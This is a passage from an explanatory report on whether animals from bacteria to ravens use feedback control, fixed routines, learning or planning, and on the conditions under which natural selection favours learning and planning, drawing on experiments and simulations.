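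With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $a_0 = 1$, a cell with no attractant rests at $m = 1$. If the signal jumps to 0.5, activity drops to 0.5 and the cell tumbles less. Methylation then rises to 1.5, which brings activity back to 1. The cell has adapted to the new level and can respond to a further increase.

A cell that swims steadily up a gradient never quite catches up. If the signal rises at a constant rate $r$, methylation has to rise at the rate $\beta r/\alpha$ to keep pace, and the feedback rule then gives

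$$a - a_0 = -\frac{\beta r}{\alpha k}$$

The activity stays below its resting value while the concentration is rising, and further below when the rise is faster. The loop therefore measures the concentration's rate of change. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes it as a differentiator combined with a filter that smooths out rapid noise.

Experiments on mutants support this account of the cell's memory. Segall, Block and Berg found that mutants with defective methylation and demethylation weighted the past second much as normal cells do, but that these mutants didn't compare it with the seconds before. After small step changes in concentration, the mutants failed to adapt over periods of up to 12 seconds.

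Earlier experiments had shown that normal cells adapt precisely even when the amounts of the proteins involved change greatly. Yi, Huang and colleagues proposed integral feedback as the explanation in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000). Integral feedback would explain this precision because the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $k$ in the simple equations affect how far the activity is disturbed and how long it takes to recover (roughly $1/\alpha k$), but not the value to which it returns. Yi and colleagues also argued that any system that adapts perfectly and robustly must contain some form of integral control.

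The loop's setpoint is a level of enzyme activity, and therefore a rate of tumbling, not a concentration of food. The cell has no model of where food might be, and it climbs the gradient only because runs in good directions last longer. In Wentworth's terms, it searches in the world rather than in a map, since it can evaluate a direction only by swimming that way. By the 2019 definition, *E. coli* is a controller and not an optimizer.

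### The wasp that repeats itself

The digger wasp *Sphex* became the standard example of an animal trapped in a fixed routine. In the familiar story, the wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She never pulls it straight in, even after forty repetitions.

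*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre saw one wasp repeat her visit forty times, and the other wasps he tested in her colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony of the same species, some distance away, the first wasp he tested seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three repetitions and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours sooner or later did the same. The next day, at another site, he found only wasps that kept repeating. Fabre concluded that the flexible wasps were a minority, which suited his belief that God had created each species with its own behaviour.

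George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who disagreed with Fabre, repeated the test on a wasp of another *Sphex* species. After they had moved her grasshopper five times, she took it directly into the nest. The next day she did so after four moves. On the last day she put it back at the entrance and ran inside seven times before dragging it in.

Both results appeared in the same paragraph of *The Science of Life*, a popular work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed it among his references when he retold the story in a 1963 book about the brain. He left out the Peckhams' result, and he also left out Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. He compared the wasp's behaviour to a set of computer subroutines.

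Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish in less obvious ways. Other philosophers and cognitive scientists then cited it as an established fact about wasps, or about insects in general.

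Meanwhile, biologists kept testing real wasps. Gerard Baerends got a related species, which hunts caterpillars, to repeat its routine up to twenty times before it dragged the prey in without first visiting the nest. Walter Teschner also found up to twenty repetitions in that species, but no more than three or four in another.

The largest experiment Keijzer reports is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She tested 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species and moved each one's prey to up to fifteen places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, while ten broke the loop and pulled the prey in. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

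The repetition is therefore real and fairly common, but not universal or endless. It may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn around inside the burrow to come out head first and grab the prey, so for them the "inspection" is a necessary part of bringing it in. Brockmann thought re-entering the nest was almost certainly an adaptive response to prey that can get stuck in the tunnel.

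Teschner also watched a wasp, number 91, face the same problem without an experimenter causing it. Her burrow was on a steep slope, and six times her caterpillar got away from her while she turned around to grab it. The seventh time, she took it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs as she turned.

Keijzer's correction doesn't show that the wasp plans. A wasp could escape the loop without comparing alternatives if her tendency to go below weakened each time she did it. The Peckhams' wasp also showed little sign of remembering her shortcut, since she went back to her usual routine each day and repeated it more often on the last day than on the first. But the experiment tests only one small step in a long sequence of behaviour, so even a wasp who fails it every time may be flexible elsewhere.

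### What insects remember and learn

Baerends's caterpillar hunters show such flexibility. Each female looks after several nests at once, at different stages, and stocks each one over several days. Baerends and his wife replaced natural nests with plaster ones so they could change the contents. They found that a wasp visits a nest without bringing prey, checks the larva's size and how many caterpillars remain, and adjusts how much food she brings. A single visit affected her behaviour for the rest of that day and even the next.

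A wasp that remembers the state of several nests isn't running one fixed sequence, but that doesn't mean she is planning. She could store the number of caterpillars in each nest and follow a rule such as "if few caterpillars remain, bring more." Her memory lets her apply the rule when she can no longer see the caterpillars.

Bumblebees can also learn actions that no ancestor needed. In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues trained them to roll a small ball to a marked spot for sugar water. Some bees first watched a trained bee move the ball furthest from the spot, but on their own turn they often moved a nearer one, so they weren't simply copying what they had seen. In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn from a trained companion to open a puzzle box that required two actions, the first of which brought no reward. Bees without a trained companion failed to open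 it.

Such results show that insects do more than run fixed routines, but they are mainly evidence of learning. A bee that uses the nearer ball may have learned that a ball at the marked spot means sugar, and then taken the easiest ball to move. To show planning, an experimenter would have to show that the bee predicted the result of using each ball before it chose one.

### A spider's detour and a jay's breakfast

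Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders and have unusually sharp eyesight. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed them on a raised platform. From there, the spiders could see prey and two walkways, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either walkway, a spider had to climb down to where it could no longer see the prey. The spiders tended to choose the walkway that led to the prey, even when they first had to move away from the prey or pass the entrance to the wrong walkway.

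*Portia* selects its route before walking it, so trial and error can't explain a correct first choice. *E. coli*, by contrast, has to swim in a direction to find out whether it is any good. However, the spider might not compare imagined journeys. It could trace a continuous path back from the prey with its eyes, turning them away wherever it finds a gap, and then head for the place where its gaze ended up. That would still be search, done by looking instead of walking, but the spider would need to remember only one location while it travelled.

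Scrub-jays hide food that they will eat later. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) had jays wake up on some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and on others in one where they didn't. When the jays could store food in the evening, they put more of it in the compartment where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment, the jays got a different breakfast in each compartment, and they tended to store in each the food that it usually lacked.

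The jays' choices bear on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which *Great ape foresight is looking great* describes as the claim that only humans can plan for a future need. A counterexample would be an animal that provides for hunger it doesn't yet feel, rather than one that stores food because it is hungry now. Critics reply that jays specialize in hiding food, so natural selection may have given them rules that work well for distributing their stores but no general ability to compare futures.

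### Ravens, tools and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tried to avoid this objection by testing ravens on tasks they had not evolved to do. Ravens rarely use tools, and nobody has seen wild ones barter. The study tested five captive, hand-raised adults, four on each kind of task.

In the tool task, the ravens learned that only a stone of the right size would open an apparatus with food inside. The next day they saw the baited apparatus but had no tool, and then an experimenter took it away. An hour later, in a different place, they could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The apparatus came back 15 minutes after they chose. The bartering task was similar, except that the ravens learned to trade a particular token to a person for food.

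One later experiment stretched the delay to 17 hours, so the ravens had to choose in the evening for the next day. Another put a small piece of food on the tray, which a raven could have immediately if it gave up the chance of better food later. A final experiment kept this temptation but let the raven use its stone or token straight away.

| Experiment | Measure | Tool task | Bartering task |
|---|---|---|---|
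| 15-minute delay | Chose the right object and later used it | About 11 of 14 trials | 143 of 144 choices correct; 77.6% of tokens exchanged |
| 17-hour delay | Chose the right object and later used it | 88.8% | 95.8% |
| 15-minute delay, with a small food reward on the tray | Chose the right object | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| Almost no delay, with the same temptation | Chose the right object | 100% | 100% |

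A bird picking at random would be right 25% of the time with four objects on the tray and 20% with five. When the tray held no stone or token, the ravens took the small food reward every time, so they did want it.

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasized the first trials. All eight first choices across the two tasks were correct, and in six cases the raven later used what it had taken. Four of the five birds succeeded in their first task, before they had experienced the delay or the consequences of their choices, so they couldn't have formed a habit of saving these objects. Kabadayi and Osvath also argued that the improvement to 100% in the last experiment showed that the ravens considered how long they would have to wait for the reward. If the objects had become attractive in themselves, the delay shouldn't have mattered.

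The study tested five birds, so it provides little evidence about how common the ability is among ravens. The results are still far from chance, and the later dispute was mostly about what produced them.

### Can associative learning explain the ravens?

*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) argues that the ravens might not have planned. In associative learning, experience strengthens or weakens links between situations, actions and rewards. Its simplest form can't explain the results, because taking a stone from a tray brings no immediate reward. But a neutral object or sound can become rewarding if it regularly comes before a reward, as a clicker's sound does in animal training. This process, called conditioned reinforcement, lets an animal learn a sequence of actions from the last one backwards.

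Lind simulated it with two kinds of memory. One, $v_{S\to B}$, holds the estimated value of doing action $B$ in situation $S$. The other, $w_S$, holds the value of the situation itself. After the animal does $B$ in $S$ and finds itself in a new situation $S'$, both change:

$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S\to B})$$

$$\Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Here $u_{S'}$ is the inborn value of the new situation, such as the taste of food, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate (not the constant in the bacterial equations). The animal then favours the actions with the highest $v$, with some randomness.

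In the token task, Lind's settings include a learning rate of 0.2 and a food value of 6. If both learned situation values start at zero, the value of facing the experimenter rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time the raven hands over the token and gets food. The next time the raven picks up a token, this leads to a situation worth 1.2, so the token's own value rises to 0.24. The value of facing the experimenter then rises to 2.16, and on the third trial the token's value reaches 0.62. With more practice, the token's value approaches 6. Lind set the small food reward at 2, so a well-trained bird will usually prefer the token and appear to show self-control, without predicting anything about the next 15 minutes.

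Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of the raven study, and did the same for a 2006 study in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for later use. The simulations reproduced the main patterns. The birds did better than the apes, partly because they had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. The simulated ravens did worse when they had to choose between the small food reward and a delayed one, and performed almost perfectly when they could use the object at once. When Lind removed the $w$ values and left only direct links between situations and actions, the simulated animals no longer learned to choose the right objects.

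This weakens both of Kabadayi and Osvath's main arguments. The ravens had exchanged tokens for rewards 35 times before the first test, so they could already have valued the token on the first trial. The effect of delay also appeared in a model that does not represent the future, because without the delay a correct choice led directly to food.

The simulated ravens didn't match the real ones exactly. They did worse in the tool task, which Lind attributed to the real birds' long experience with people and objects. In the token task, the real birds' performance fell more sharply than the simulated birds' when the food reward tempted them. Nobody had measured how much the ravens valued each food at the start, so an exact comparison wasn't possible. Lind also left out food storing, so his argument doesn't explain the jays' behavior. He concluded that associative learning could fully account for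 the raven and ape results, but he didn't claim that anyone had shown it to be the cause.

Part of the dispute over whether ravens plan is about what "planning" means. In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), a reply to critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that an animal can't currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind pointed out that his simulated animals meet this definition even though they can't imagine any outcome. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (2019), Hampton wrote that the raven study "does not demonstrate planning in ravens" and asked for experiments that test other explanations directly.

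Osvath and Kabadayi defended the raven results in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time* (2019), a reply to a theory that divides thinking about time into two systems. They objected that the theory's proponents had described the results incorrectly. A similar exchange followed in 2021 over whether New Caledonian crows plan which tool they will need.

Lind's objection holds under this report's definition of planning, which requires an animal to predict and compare consequences. The raven data are compatible with planning but don't establish it. His simulated raven is still hard to classify under the 2019 definition of an optimizer, because it compares the objects on the tray by their stored values, which looks like a very small search, but never predicts what any choice would lead to.

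### Telling a plan from a habit

Planning and a well-trained habit produce different behavior only after a change whose consequences the animal hasn't yet experienced. The same is true of the predictive thermostat and the stored table of heating times. Lind recommended testing for this difference with a method psychologists already use on other animals. The experimenter changes the value of an outcome and then tests the animal without rewards, so that it can't learn the right answer during the test.

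For ravens, the experiment might use two tokens, a red one that the bird can exchange for meat and a blue one that it can exchange for nuts. In Lind's model, both tokens have a value of 6 after enough practice. With no tokens in sight, the experimenter then lets the bird eat meat until it no longer wants any, and afterwards offers it both tokens. The red token's value in the model is still 6, because it changes only when the bird goes through the exchange again, so the simulated bird would be as likely to choose red as blue. A bird that predicts what each token will bring should choose blue on the first trial.

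Research on learning algorithms draws a similar distinction. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, contrasts planning by exploring routes through an internal map with an influential theory of dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain, in which animals learn sequences of actions by reinforcement and chaining, without search. Researchers call the first method "model-based" and the second "model-free". Daw and Dayan (2014), in *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation*, consider it largely a truism that humans and other animals build models of their surroundings and use them for prediction and control, although such models require far more computation. Doubts about what the raven experiments show are therefore not a general reason to deny that animals plan.

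Changes in the surroundings can serve the same purpose as changes in value. An animal might explore a maze without food and later find food in one corner. If it then takes the shortest route from a new starting point, it is using knowledge that no reward had reinforced. Blocking a familiar path and opening a new one is a similar test.

None of these tests is conclusive alone. A raven that chose the blue token would have shown that it expected meat from one token and nuts from the other, but it might have looked only one step ahead. The evidence would be stronger if an animal handled several kinds of change correctly on its first attempt, in multi-step tasks and in activities for which its species has no special adaptation. Brain recordings could add to this if they showed the animal representing one possible route and then another before choosing.

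### One animal, several mechanisms

The evidence supports the following classification, which applies to particular behaviours and not to whole species.

| Animal and behaviour | Mechanism with the best support | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* climbing a gradient | Feedback control | Very little, since the chemistry is known in detail |
| *Sphex* re-entering her burrow | A largely fixed response | Why some wasps break the loop |
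| Caterpillar-hunting wasp stocking several nests | Stored information that guides a response rule | Whether she predicts what each larva will need |
| Bumblebee moving a ball or opening a box | Within-lifetime learning | Whether she compares options before acting |
| *Portia* choosing a detour | Possibly planning | Whether tracing a path by eye is enough |
| Scrub-jay storing food for the morning | Possibly planning | Whether specialized rules for storing food explain it |
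| Raven saving a stone or token | Within-lifetime learning, possibly with planning | How it would choose after a change in the reward's value |

The mechanisms also work together. The raven that saves a token overnight balances on its perch by feedback control, blinks by reflex, and learned the token's value from dozens of exchanges. If it does plan, it bases its predictions on what it learned and needs feedback control to carry out its choice. Human planners also combine these mechanisms. Someone who compares two routes to a station before leaving home has learned where the streets go, corrects each step by feedback, and jumps by reflex at the sound of a car horn.

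## When does natural selection favour learning and planning?

A fixed response works from birth and needs little nervous tissue. An animal that learns makes mistakes while learning, and one that plans also needs time and some internal model of its surroundings. Selection favours these abilities only where their benefits to reproduction outweigh these drawbacks. Biologists have tested this directly for learning by breeding fruit flies for dozens of generations under controlled conditions. The evidence on planning comes mostly from computer simulations.

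### Change at the right speed

David Stephens, who studies animal behaviour, argued in 1991 that whether natural selection favours learning depends on how fast the surroundings change, not just whether they change. As *On the Evolution of Learning* summarizes his argument, learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. If nothing ever changes, a fixed response works and takes fewer resources, and if everything changes at random all the time, past experience doesn't help predict the future.

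Suppose an animal lives for ten days and chooses each day between two foods, only one of which is nourishing. One type of animal always eats the food that was good for its ancestors. The other picks at random on the first day and from then on eats whatever was good the day before. On average, they eat well on this many days:

| When the good food changes, at random | Fixed preference | Learner |
|---|---|---|
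| Never | 10 | 9.5 |
| Only between generations | 5 | 9.5 |
| Every day | 5 | 5 |

The learner does better only in the middle case. When the food changes every day, the two types do equally well, so selection would favour the fixed preference if learning had even a small drawback.

### Fruit flies that evolved to learn

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, created the middle case in the laboratory. They let flies lay eggs on jelly made with either orange or pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Mery and Kawecki then replaced both dishes with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again three hours later. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the flavour that had not been bitter at the start.

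The bitter jelly was pineapple in one generation and orange in the next. An inborn preference for orange would therefore help a fly's offspring in one generation and hurt them in the following one. But within a fly's lifetime, the bitter taste reliably showed which flavour to avoid, so a fly that remembered which one had been bitter would lay more eggs on the other.

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes eight experimental and eight control populations, each with 150 adults per generation. The controls had the same choice of jellies, but without quinine. At the start, tasting quinine had no detectable effect on where flies laid their eggs hours later. From about the 15th generation, the experimental flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the correct jelly than the controls did. Mery and Kawecki followed the populations for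 51 generations, but most of the change came in the first 20.

Mery's tests suggest that the flies had evolved better learning rather than a new inborn preference, a stronger dislike of quinine or a sharper sense of smell. Without quinine, experimental and control flies showed the same preference for orange. They also avoided a bitter jelly equally after 315 minutes of exposure, so neither group disliked quinine more. Both groups responded in the same way to increasingly diluted fruit juice.

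The experimental flies learned faster and remembered longer than the controls. A single 45-minute exposure changed their preference, while the controls needed 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. Three hours after a longer training session, the experimental flies still avoided the jelly that had been bitter, whereas the controls showed no detectable effect after two hours. The improvement also carried over to apple and tomato jellies, which neither group's ancestors had encountered during the experiment.

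Mery estimated that by the 23rd generation, better learning gave the experimental flies a 15% advantage in fitness under these conditions. The estimate assumes that a fly's contribution to the next generation depends only on the share of its eggs it lays on the correct jelly. Flies also seem to use learning in surroundings more natural than a cage with two dishes. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* (Zrelec, Zini and colleagues, 2013) found that in a large greenhouse, what flies had learned about the taste of two foods affected which smell attracted them.

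### Reliable experience and a fixed best choice

The flies' surroundings changed in a regular way, and quinine was always a reliable cue. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) distinguished two meanings of "change". One is how often the same action is best from one generation to the next. The other is how reliably experience shows which action is best.

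A simple calculation shows why both matter. Let $f$ be the chance that the usual best choice is best in a given generation, $r$ the chance that experience points to the right choice, and $c$ the cost of learning, measured on the same scale. A fly that always makes the usual choice is right with probability $f$, and a fly that follows its experience is right with probability $r$. Selection favours learning when

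$$r - c > f$$

If orange is best in 60% of generations and experience is right 90% of the time, a fly that learns does better than one that always chooses orange, unless the drawbacks of learning outweigh its 30-point advantage in accuracy. If orange is best in 95% of generations, a fly that always chooses orange does better than one that relies on the same experience, even though the best choice sometimes changes.

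Dunlap and Stephens varied both quantities in populations of fruit flies. Dunlap's dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that after 30 generations the combination of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. This experiment supports Stephens's kind of argument more strongly than the quinine experiment alone, because it included conditions under which non-learning should evolve.

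Selection can also shape what an animal learns about. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a sweet-tasting drink followed by sickness, but not one followed by an electric shock. To see whether such a bias could evolve, Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, raised flies in settings where smell, colour, both or neither reliably showed where to lay eggs. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from populations with reliable colours did the opposite.

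### The price of learning

Flies in the quinine experiment evolved better learning in fewer than 20 generations in a cage, so in principle they could have evolved it long before. A likely reason they hadn't is that better learning makes flies worse at something else. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) found that larvae from the populations with improved learning competed less well than larvae from the controls. This disadvantage affects a larva whether or not it ever learns anything as an adult. Inbreeding could have produced the same weakness, but a separate test found no sign of it.

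Using the ability to learn has a further disadvantage. Mery gave some flies a learning task every day and kept others in similar conditions with nothing to learn. The flies that had to learn laid fewer eggs and became worse at learning. If the world changes so often that an animal must constantly relearn, this disadvantage could cancel the benefit of learning.

Learning ability also trades off against lifespan. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that young flies from long-lived populations showed almost 40% less learning than other young flies, though the difference disappeared with age. They describe the trade-off as symmetrical because better learners also lived shorter lives. In *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki suggests that such trade-offs may explain why fruit flies still have the potential to evolve better learning.

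A fly can learn in this way without planning, so better learning alone doesn't make it an optimizer by the 2019 definition. The experiments show that selection can quickly improve within-lifetime learning under the right conditions, but with measurable drawbacks.

### How learning can turn a peak into a slope

Natural selection may be unable to reach a very useful design, because it can only build on small changes that are each at least roughly an improvement. A design is reachable if a path of such changes leads to it. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) that learning can create a path where there was none. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed a version of it in 1896.

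Their simulated organism has a brain with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. The brain is useful only if all 20 are set correctly, and 19 correct settings are no better than none. Without learning, selection therefore can't favour organisms that are closer to the right combination. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways to set the connections, so a population of 1,000 would produce the right one by chance about once in 1,000 generations, and mating would then usually break it up.

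Hinton and Nowlan therefore allowed a third version of each gene, which leaves its connection open. During its life, the organism tries random settings of its open connections, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the right combination. An organism that succeeds sooner has more offspring. If $n$ is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds, its fitness is

$$F = 1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

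An organism born with the right combination scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1. Any organism with even one gene fixed the wrong way is stuck at 1, because no amount of guessing can correct that gene. For organisms whose fixed genes are all correct, the formula gives these average scores:

| Connections left open | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
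| 8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

The isolated peak now has a slope around it. An organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to try, so it has a fair chance of finding the right one in 1,000 guesses. An offspring with twelve correct genes and eight open ones has only 256 combinations to try and will usually find the right one much earlier. Selection can favour each such step, even though neither organism was born with a working brain.

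At the start of the simulation, each gene had a 25% chance of being correct, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being open. The chance that an organism had no wrong genes was $0.75^{20}$, so only about three in every 1,000 had any chance of finding the correct settings. Those few were enough for selection to soon remove almost all the wrong versions and make the correct ones much more common. Organisms passed on only the genes they were born with, not the settings they had discovered, but those genes spread because they had made the discovery easier.

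Many connections stayed open because selection only weakly favours fixing the remaining genes once learning is quick. As the table shows, an organism with five open connections needs only about 32 guesses, so it scores 19.4, almost as much as one with none. Learning therefore sped up evolution far from the peak but slowed it near the peak.

The model generously assumes that the organism recognizes the right combination as soon as it tries it, that guessing takes only time, and that without learning, a partly right combination is no better than a wrong one. If partial solutions were already useful, selection could build on them without learning, and learning might only hide the differences between good and bad genes. Mery cites later models by R. W. Anderson and Lauren Ancel, which suggest that learning speeds up evolution only under quite restricted conditions.

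Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, tested this on flies. This time the correct jelly was the same in every generation, orange for some populations and pineapple for others. For each fruit, some populations got the quinine clue and others didn't. The experiment ran for 47 generations, though an insecticide accident destroyed 14 of the 39 populations.

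Among the flies selected for pineapple, those that could learn evolved a stronger inborn preference for it than those that couldn't, but among the flies selected for orange, the learners evolved a weaker one. Mery argues that the effect depends on whether learning widens or narrows the difference in success between flies with better and worse inborn preferences. The two directions in Hinton and Nowlan's table are an extreme case of this.

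The populations with the quinine clue also became better learners, although their surroundings never changed from one generation to the next, so Stephens's condition is not strictly necessary. A model by Daniel Papaj had predicted this, because learning helps as long as the inborn response falls short of the best one. The result doesn't show that flies would keep their improved learning once the inborn response matched the best one, and they might well lose it, given the drawbacks of learning.

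### Can selection find gradient descent?

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms learn by blind guessing, a very poor method. Real nervous systems do better, and one hypothesis is that evolution led brains to approximate the gradients used to train artificial networks. Shen (2025), in *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection*, tested whether simulated evolution could find such a method. The program evolved mathematical functions to replace the usual gradients in training neural networks. The surviving functions came close to the real gradient calculations, and networks trained with them learned their tasks.

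Shen calls this the first quantitative evidence that gradient descent can emerge by evolution, but David Chalmers reported a similar result in 1990. In his paper *The Evolution of Learning*, a genetic algorithm rediscovered the delta rule, which is gradient descent for single-layer networks. Shen's result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the experiment provided the network and the procedure for applying updates, and selection had to find only the update formula. The result makes an evolved gradient rule more plausible, but it doesn't show that animals have one. It also has little bearing on planning, since a brain could use gradients to improve its reflexes.

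### Planning and the distance an animal can see

A commenter on *Optimisation* guessed that selection produces predictive agents when the environment is so complicated, and varies so much from place to place, that it is easiest to let the agent work out the local details. But a learner can also adapt to local details, so this doesn't fully explain planning. Planning has a clearer advantage over trial and error when mistakes are fatal. An animal that tastes a bitter jelly survives and can avoid it next time, but one that tries an escape route leading to a predator is likely to die before it can use the lesson.

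An animal can plan an escape only if it notices the predator early enough. *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that even the clearest water severely limits vision, so an object is usually within striking range by the time a fish can see it. Fish have extremely quick escape responses, controlled by a special pathway in the brain. Over land, visual range is at least a hundred times greater. If a predator approaches at 2 metres per second, an animal that notices it 2 metres away has one second to act, while an animal that notices it 200 metres away has 100 seconds.

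In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated this situation with a prey animal trying to reach safety while a predator hunted it. They varied how far the prey could see, how much clutter blocked its view and how many possible futures it examined before moving, then compared how often it survived.

In conditions like those in water, planning gave little benefit. On land, the benefit depended on the habitat and was greatest in a patchy, savanna-like landscape with clusters of open and closed ground. In a bare, open space, a prey animal has nowhere to hide, so planning gives it few better options than running. In very dense cover, it can't see enough to make useful predictions. Habits did about as well as planning at these two extremes. In a patchy landscape, the prey can see the predator from a distance and also get out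 of its sight. Each route changes what both animals will see next, so the prey benefits from imagining several before choosing one.

The simulation measures how useful planning is to an animal that can already plan. Mugan and MacIver gave the prey its planning procedure, so the results can't show that small, useful steps lead from a reflex to a planner. They also measured survival in a chase, and left out the food a larger brain would need and the years it might take to grow. Comparisons between living species offer only loose support. Mugan and MacIver consider it uncontroversial that land animals have more elaborate cognitive abilities than fish, but the two groups differ in many ways besides how far they can see, and the octopus, known for its flexible behaviour, lives in water.

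### Evolving agents that cross a river

Another group of simulations left more to selection. Edward Robinson, Timothy Ellis and Alastair Channon described the river-crossing task in *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours in Novel and Dynamic Environments* (2007). An agent on a grid has to reach a resource on the far side of a river, and it dies if it steps into the water or onto a trap. To cross, it must build a bridge by carrying stones to the river and dropping them in. The agent can avoid a trap by reacting to what is nearby, but moving a stone brings no reward until the bridge is complete.

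The agent had two connected networks. One, whose weights evolved, determined which kinds of object were attractive or repellent at the moment. The other placed these values on a map of the grid and spread them from each square to its neighbours. In a simplified version, the resource has a value of 1 and the value halves with every step away from it, so neighbouring squares get 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on. Obstacles block the spread, so the values lead around them. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value will reach the goal, even if the route first leads away from it.

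Agents evolved that could build bridges and reach the resource. But Robinson, Ellis and Channon designed the map-like network, which did the part of the task that most resembles planning. Evolution produced a set of preferences, such as an attraction to stones when carrying none and to water when carrying one. These preferences are closer to heuristics than to a search through possible futures, since the agent never has to represent the finished bridge.

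Adam Stanton and Channon later gave the agents three-dimensional bodies to control in *Incremental Neuroevolution of Reactive and Deliberative 3D Agents* (2015). In *Evolving Robust, Deliberate Motion Planning with a Shallow Convolutional Neural Network* (2018), Ben Jolley and Channon evolved the route-finding itself. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every place on a map, which suits passing values from square to square. Selection still had to find the weights, so this is better evidence that selection can produce a route planner, at least when the designers choose a suitable architecture.

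James Borg, Channon and Charles Day reported in 2011 that genetic evolution could not reach some solutions to a harder version of the task, even when agents faced the difficulties step by step. Agents that could also copy one another, with occasional errors, found and kept those solutions. As in Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning during life let selection reach designs that it could not reach alone.

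The researchers tested all these agents in small worlds, on tasks chosen because they called for deliberation. The experiments show that selection can produce deliberation when it is rewarded and the agent has suitable parts. They are much weaker evidence about how often natural environments meet both conditions.

### Why a reflex can remain the better design

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in *Metabolic Costs and Evolutionary Implications of Human Brain Development* (2014) that this share reaches about two-thirds in childhood, and that children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains need the most energy. The brain uses this energy for sight, movement and language as well as planning. Slow growth is still a disadvantage, because an animal that takes longer to mature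 is more likely to die before it reproduces.

An animal that relies on learning also performs poorly while it is inexperienced. Mery's examples include bumblebees, which need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and young birds that die because they are not yet good at finding food. A planner that has to learn its model of the world faces a similar difficulty, since its plans will be poor until the model is good. Dunlap and Stephens (2016) add in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* that predictions about when learning should evolve ought to include opportunity costs, meaning what the animal could have gained by doing something else.

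The costs can be put together in a rough formula. Let $b$ be the benefit of making a better choice, $d$ the loss from making it later, $n$ the number of times in a life that the choice comes up, and $c$ the lifetime cost of the extra tissue and slower growth. Planning is worth having when

$$n(b - d) > c$$

Suppose planning would raise an animal's chance of surviving an attack by 5 percentage points, but the delay would lower it by 10. Then $b - d$ is negative, and the reflex is better however often attacks occur. If the animal sees the predator earlier and the delay lowers its chance by only 1 point, planning gains 4 points per attack. If the burden of the brain is equivalent to a 10-point loss, the animal must face at least three attacks in its lifetime for planning to be the better strategy.

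This helps to explain why *E. coli* does not plan. It detects only the chemicals that reach its surface, so it lacks the information about distant food that even a perfect planner would need. Its feedback loop needs only a few proteins and already moves it up the chemical gradient.

Many insects face a different problem when they choose where to lay their eggs. As Mery notes, the adult has usually never met its parents and will never meet its offspring, and it often lays on a material that it doesn't otherwise use. It may therefore never find out whether it chose well. Learning needs that feedback, and planning needs some knowledge of what the larvae will require. Charles Darwin realized that such instincts could not have begun as habits that individuals acquired. Selection can still improve them, because mothers with worse instincts leave fewer surviving young.

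## Do human planners show that selection tends to produce planners?

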